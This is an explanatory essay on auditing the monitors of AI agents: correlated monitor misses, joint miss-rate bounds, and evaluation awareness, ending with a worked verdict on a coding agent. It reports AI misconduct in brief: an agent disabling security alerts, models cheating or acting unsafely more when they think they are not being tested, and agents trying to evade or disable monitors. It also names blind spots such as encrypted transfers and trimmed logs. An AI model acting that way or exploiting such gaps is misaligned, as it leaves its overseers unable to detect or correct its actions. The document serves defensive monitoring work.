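Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of violations, and staff investigate if either raises an alarm. If the misses are independent, both monitors miss 10% × 10% = 1% of violations. If they always miss the same ones, the pair still misses 10%. For a correlation r between 0 and 1, the rate is:

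joint miss rate = 0.01 + 0.09 × r

A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%. The pair may also raise more false alarms, up to 2% if each monitor raises 1%.

Assuming that language models make errors independently is a poor default. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

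Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, whereas a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The count is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together.

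Suppose three monitors each miss 10 of 100 violations, and every pair has two misses in common. Two violations escape all three monitors if every pair shares the same two misses, but none do if each pair shares a different two.

These studies used exam questions, so their results may not apply to monitoring. But *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors of program code and found that panels rarely beat the best single monitor and that better monitors agreed with each other more.

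Different kinds of monitor can also fail together if they share equipment. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) mentions a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this instruction to include monitoring notifications and turned off security alerts. A file monitor and a network monitor that both reported through Slack could have stopped reporting at the same time.

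The auditor should run all the monitors on the same planted violations and count those that every monitor missed. If there are none in 300, the upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 1% at the 5% level. Multiplying two separate limits of 1% to get 0.01% would assume that the monitors miss violations independently. Even if they did, the result would be hard to interpret, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, combining such limits makes the result more conservative than the 5% level implies.

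### Trials that the agent recognises

All these limits assume that the planted violations resemble those that would happen in real use. If the agent itself commits the planted violations, it may recognise the test and behave differently.

Some models behave better when they think someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment, which its author calls very tentative, that added a line to a prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, reports a similar pattern. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't.

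OpenAI found the opposite in a study of six models. According to Infobae, it compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar cases from real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test measured resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they then treated the warning as an attack. The researchers caution that the real cases matched the test only approximately.

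An auditor can't solve the problem by discarding trials in which the model mentions a test, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found at least three weakly related kinds of awareness, so a model that scores low on one kind may still have the others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

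Running more trials of the same kind doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. The auditor can instead use violations from several sources. The agent's awareness doesn't affect tests that use staff-written scripts to copy data out, but an agent trying to avoid detection might use methods the staff didn't think of. Recorded incidents show what agents have done, but they include only the violations that somebody noticed.

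Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI has tested its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable the monitors. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour, though these audits don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. It argues that fixed tests, observation and audits together give stronger evidence than any one of them.

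### A verdict on the coding agent

Suppose the company whose coding agent runs on Claude Fable 5.1 wants to know whether the agent leaked customer records in September. One monitor searches traffic through the company's web gateway for customer records, and a language model reads the agent's tool calls and results. The table shows the evidence, with invented figures.

| Part of the verdict | Finding |
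|---|---|
| Target | Whether the agent sent customer records outside the company's machines in its September sessions |
| Observer | The company's security team, which doesn't have the model's weights |
| Channels covered | Gateway traffic for all 4,000 sessions; tool calls and results for 3,880 |
| Sealed channels | Raw reasoning, activations, and anything the agent encrypted before sending it |
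| Lost information | Tool results from 120 long sessions, which the software trimmed without logging |
| Measured detection | Of 300 scripted transfers through the gateway, the gateway monitor missed 12 and the language model missed 9, but none escaped both |
| Alarms in September | Six, all harmless according to the staff who investigated them |
| Assumptions | The list of exits is complete, the agent could not alter the records, staff judged the alarms correctly, and real transfers would resemble the scripted ones |

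The sealed reasoning matters less for this target than it would for a question about the agent's motives. The lost tool results matter more. In those 120 sessions the company has only the gateway monitor to rely on, and that monitor missed 4% of the scripted transfers. A justified verdict could read:

> We found no transfer of customer records through the gateway in the agent's September sessions. Together, our monitors caught all 300 scripted transfers, so with 95% confidence they miss fewer than about 1% of transfers like these. In 120 sessions we had only the gateway monitor, which missed 4% of the scripted transfers. We cannot rule out transfers that the agent encrypted or sent through an exit we don't know about.

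An overstated verdict would be:

> We monitor the agent completely, and it cannot leak customer data.

"Completely" is wrong because the trials allow for some misses, and because encrypted transfers and unknown exits remain possible. "Cannot" is a claim about ability, which a month without a detected leak does not support. The company could support it with other evidence, for instance by showing that the agent's machines hold no customer records and cannot reach any. It would then have to test the access controls that the claim depends on.

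The verdict applies to September and to the agent as it was then. If the company switches from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, it should repeat any trials in which the agent itself acts, because peralice's results suggest the newer model responds much more strongly to being told about a test. The scripted transfers would still measure how well the gateway monitor catches those methods, but the new model might use different ones.
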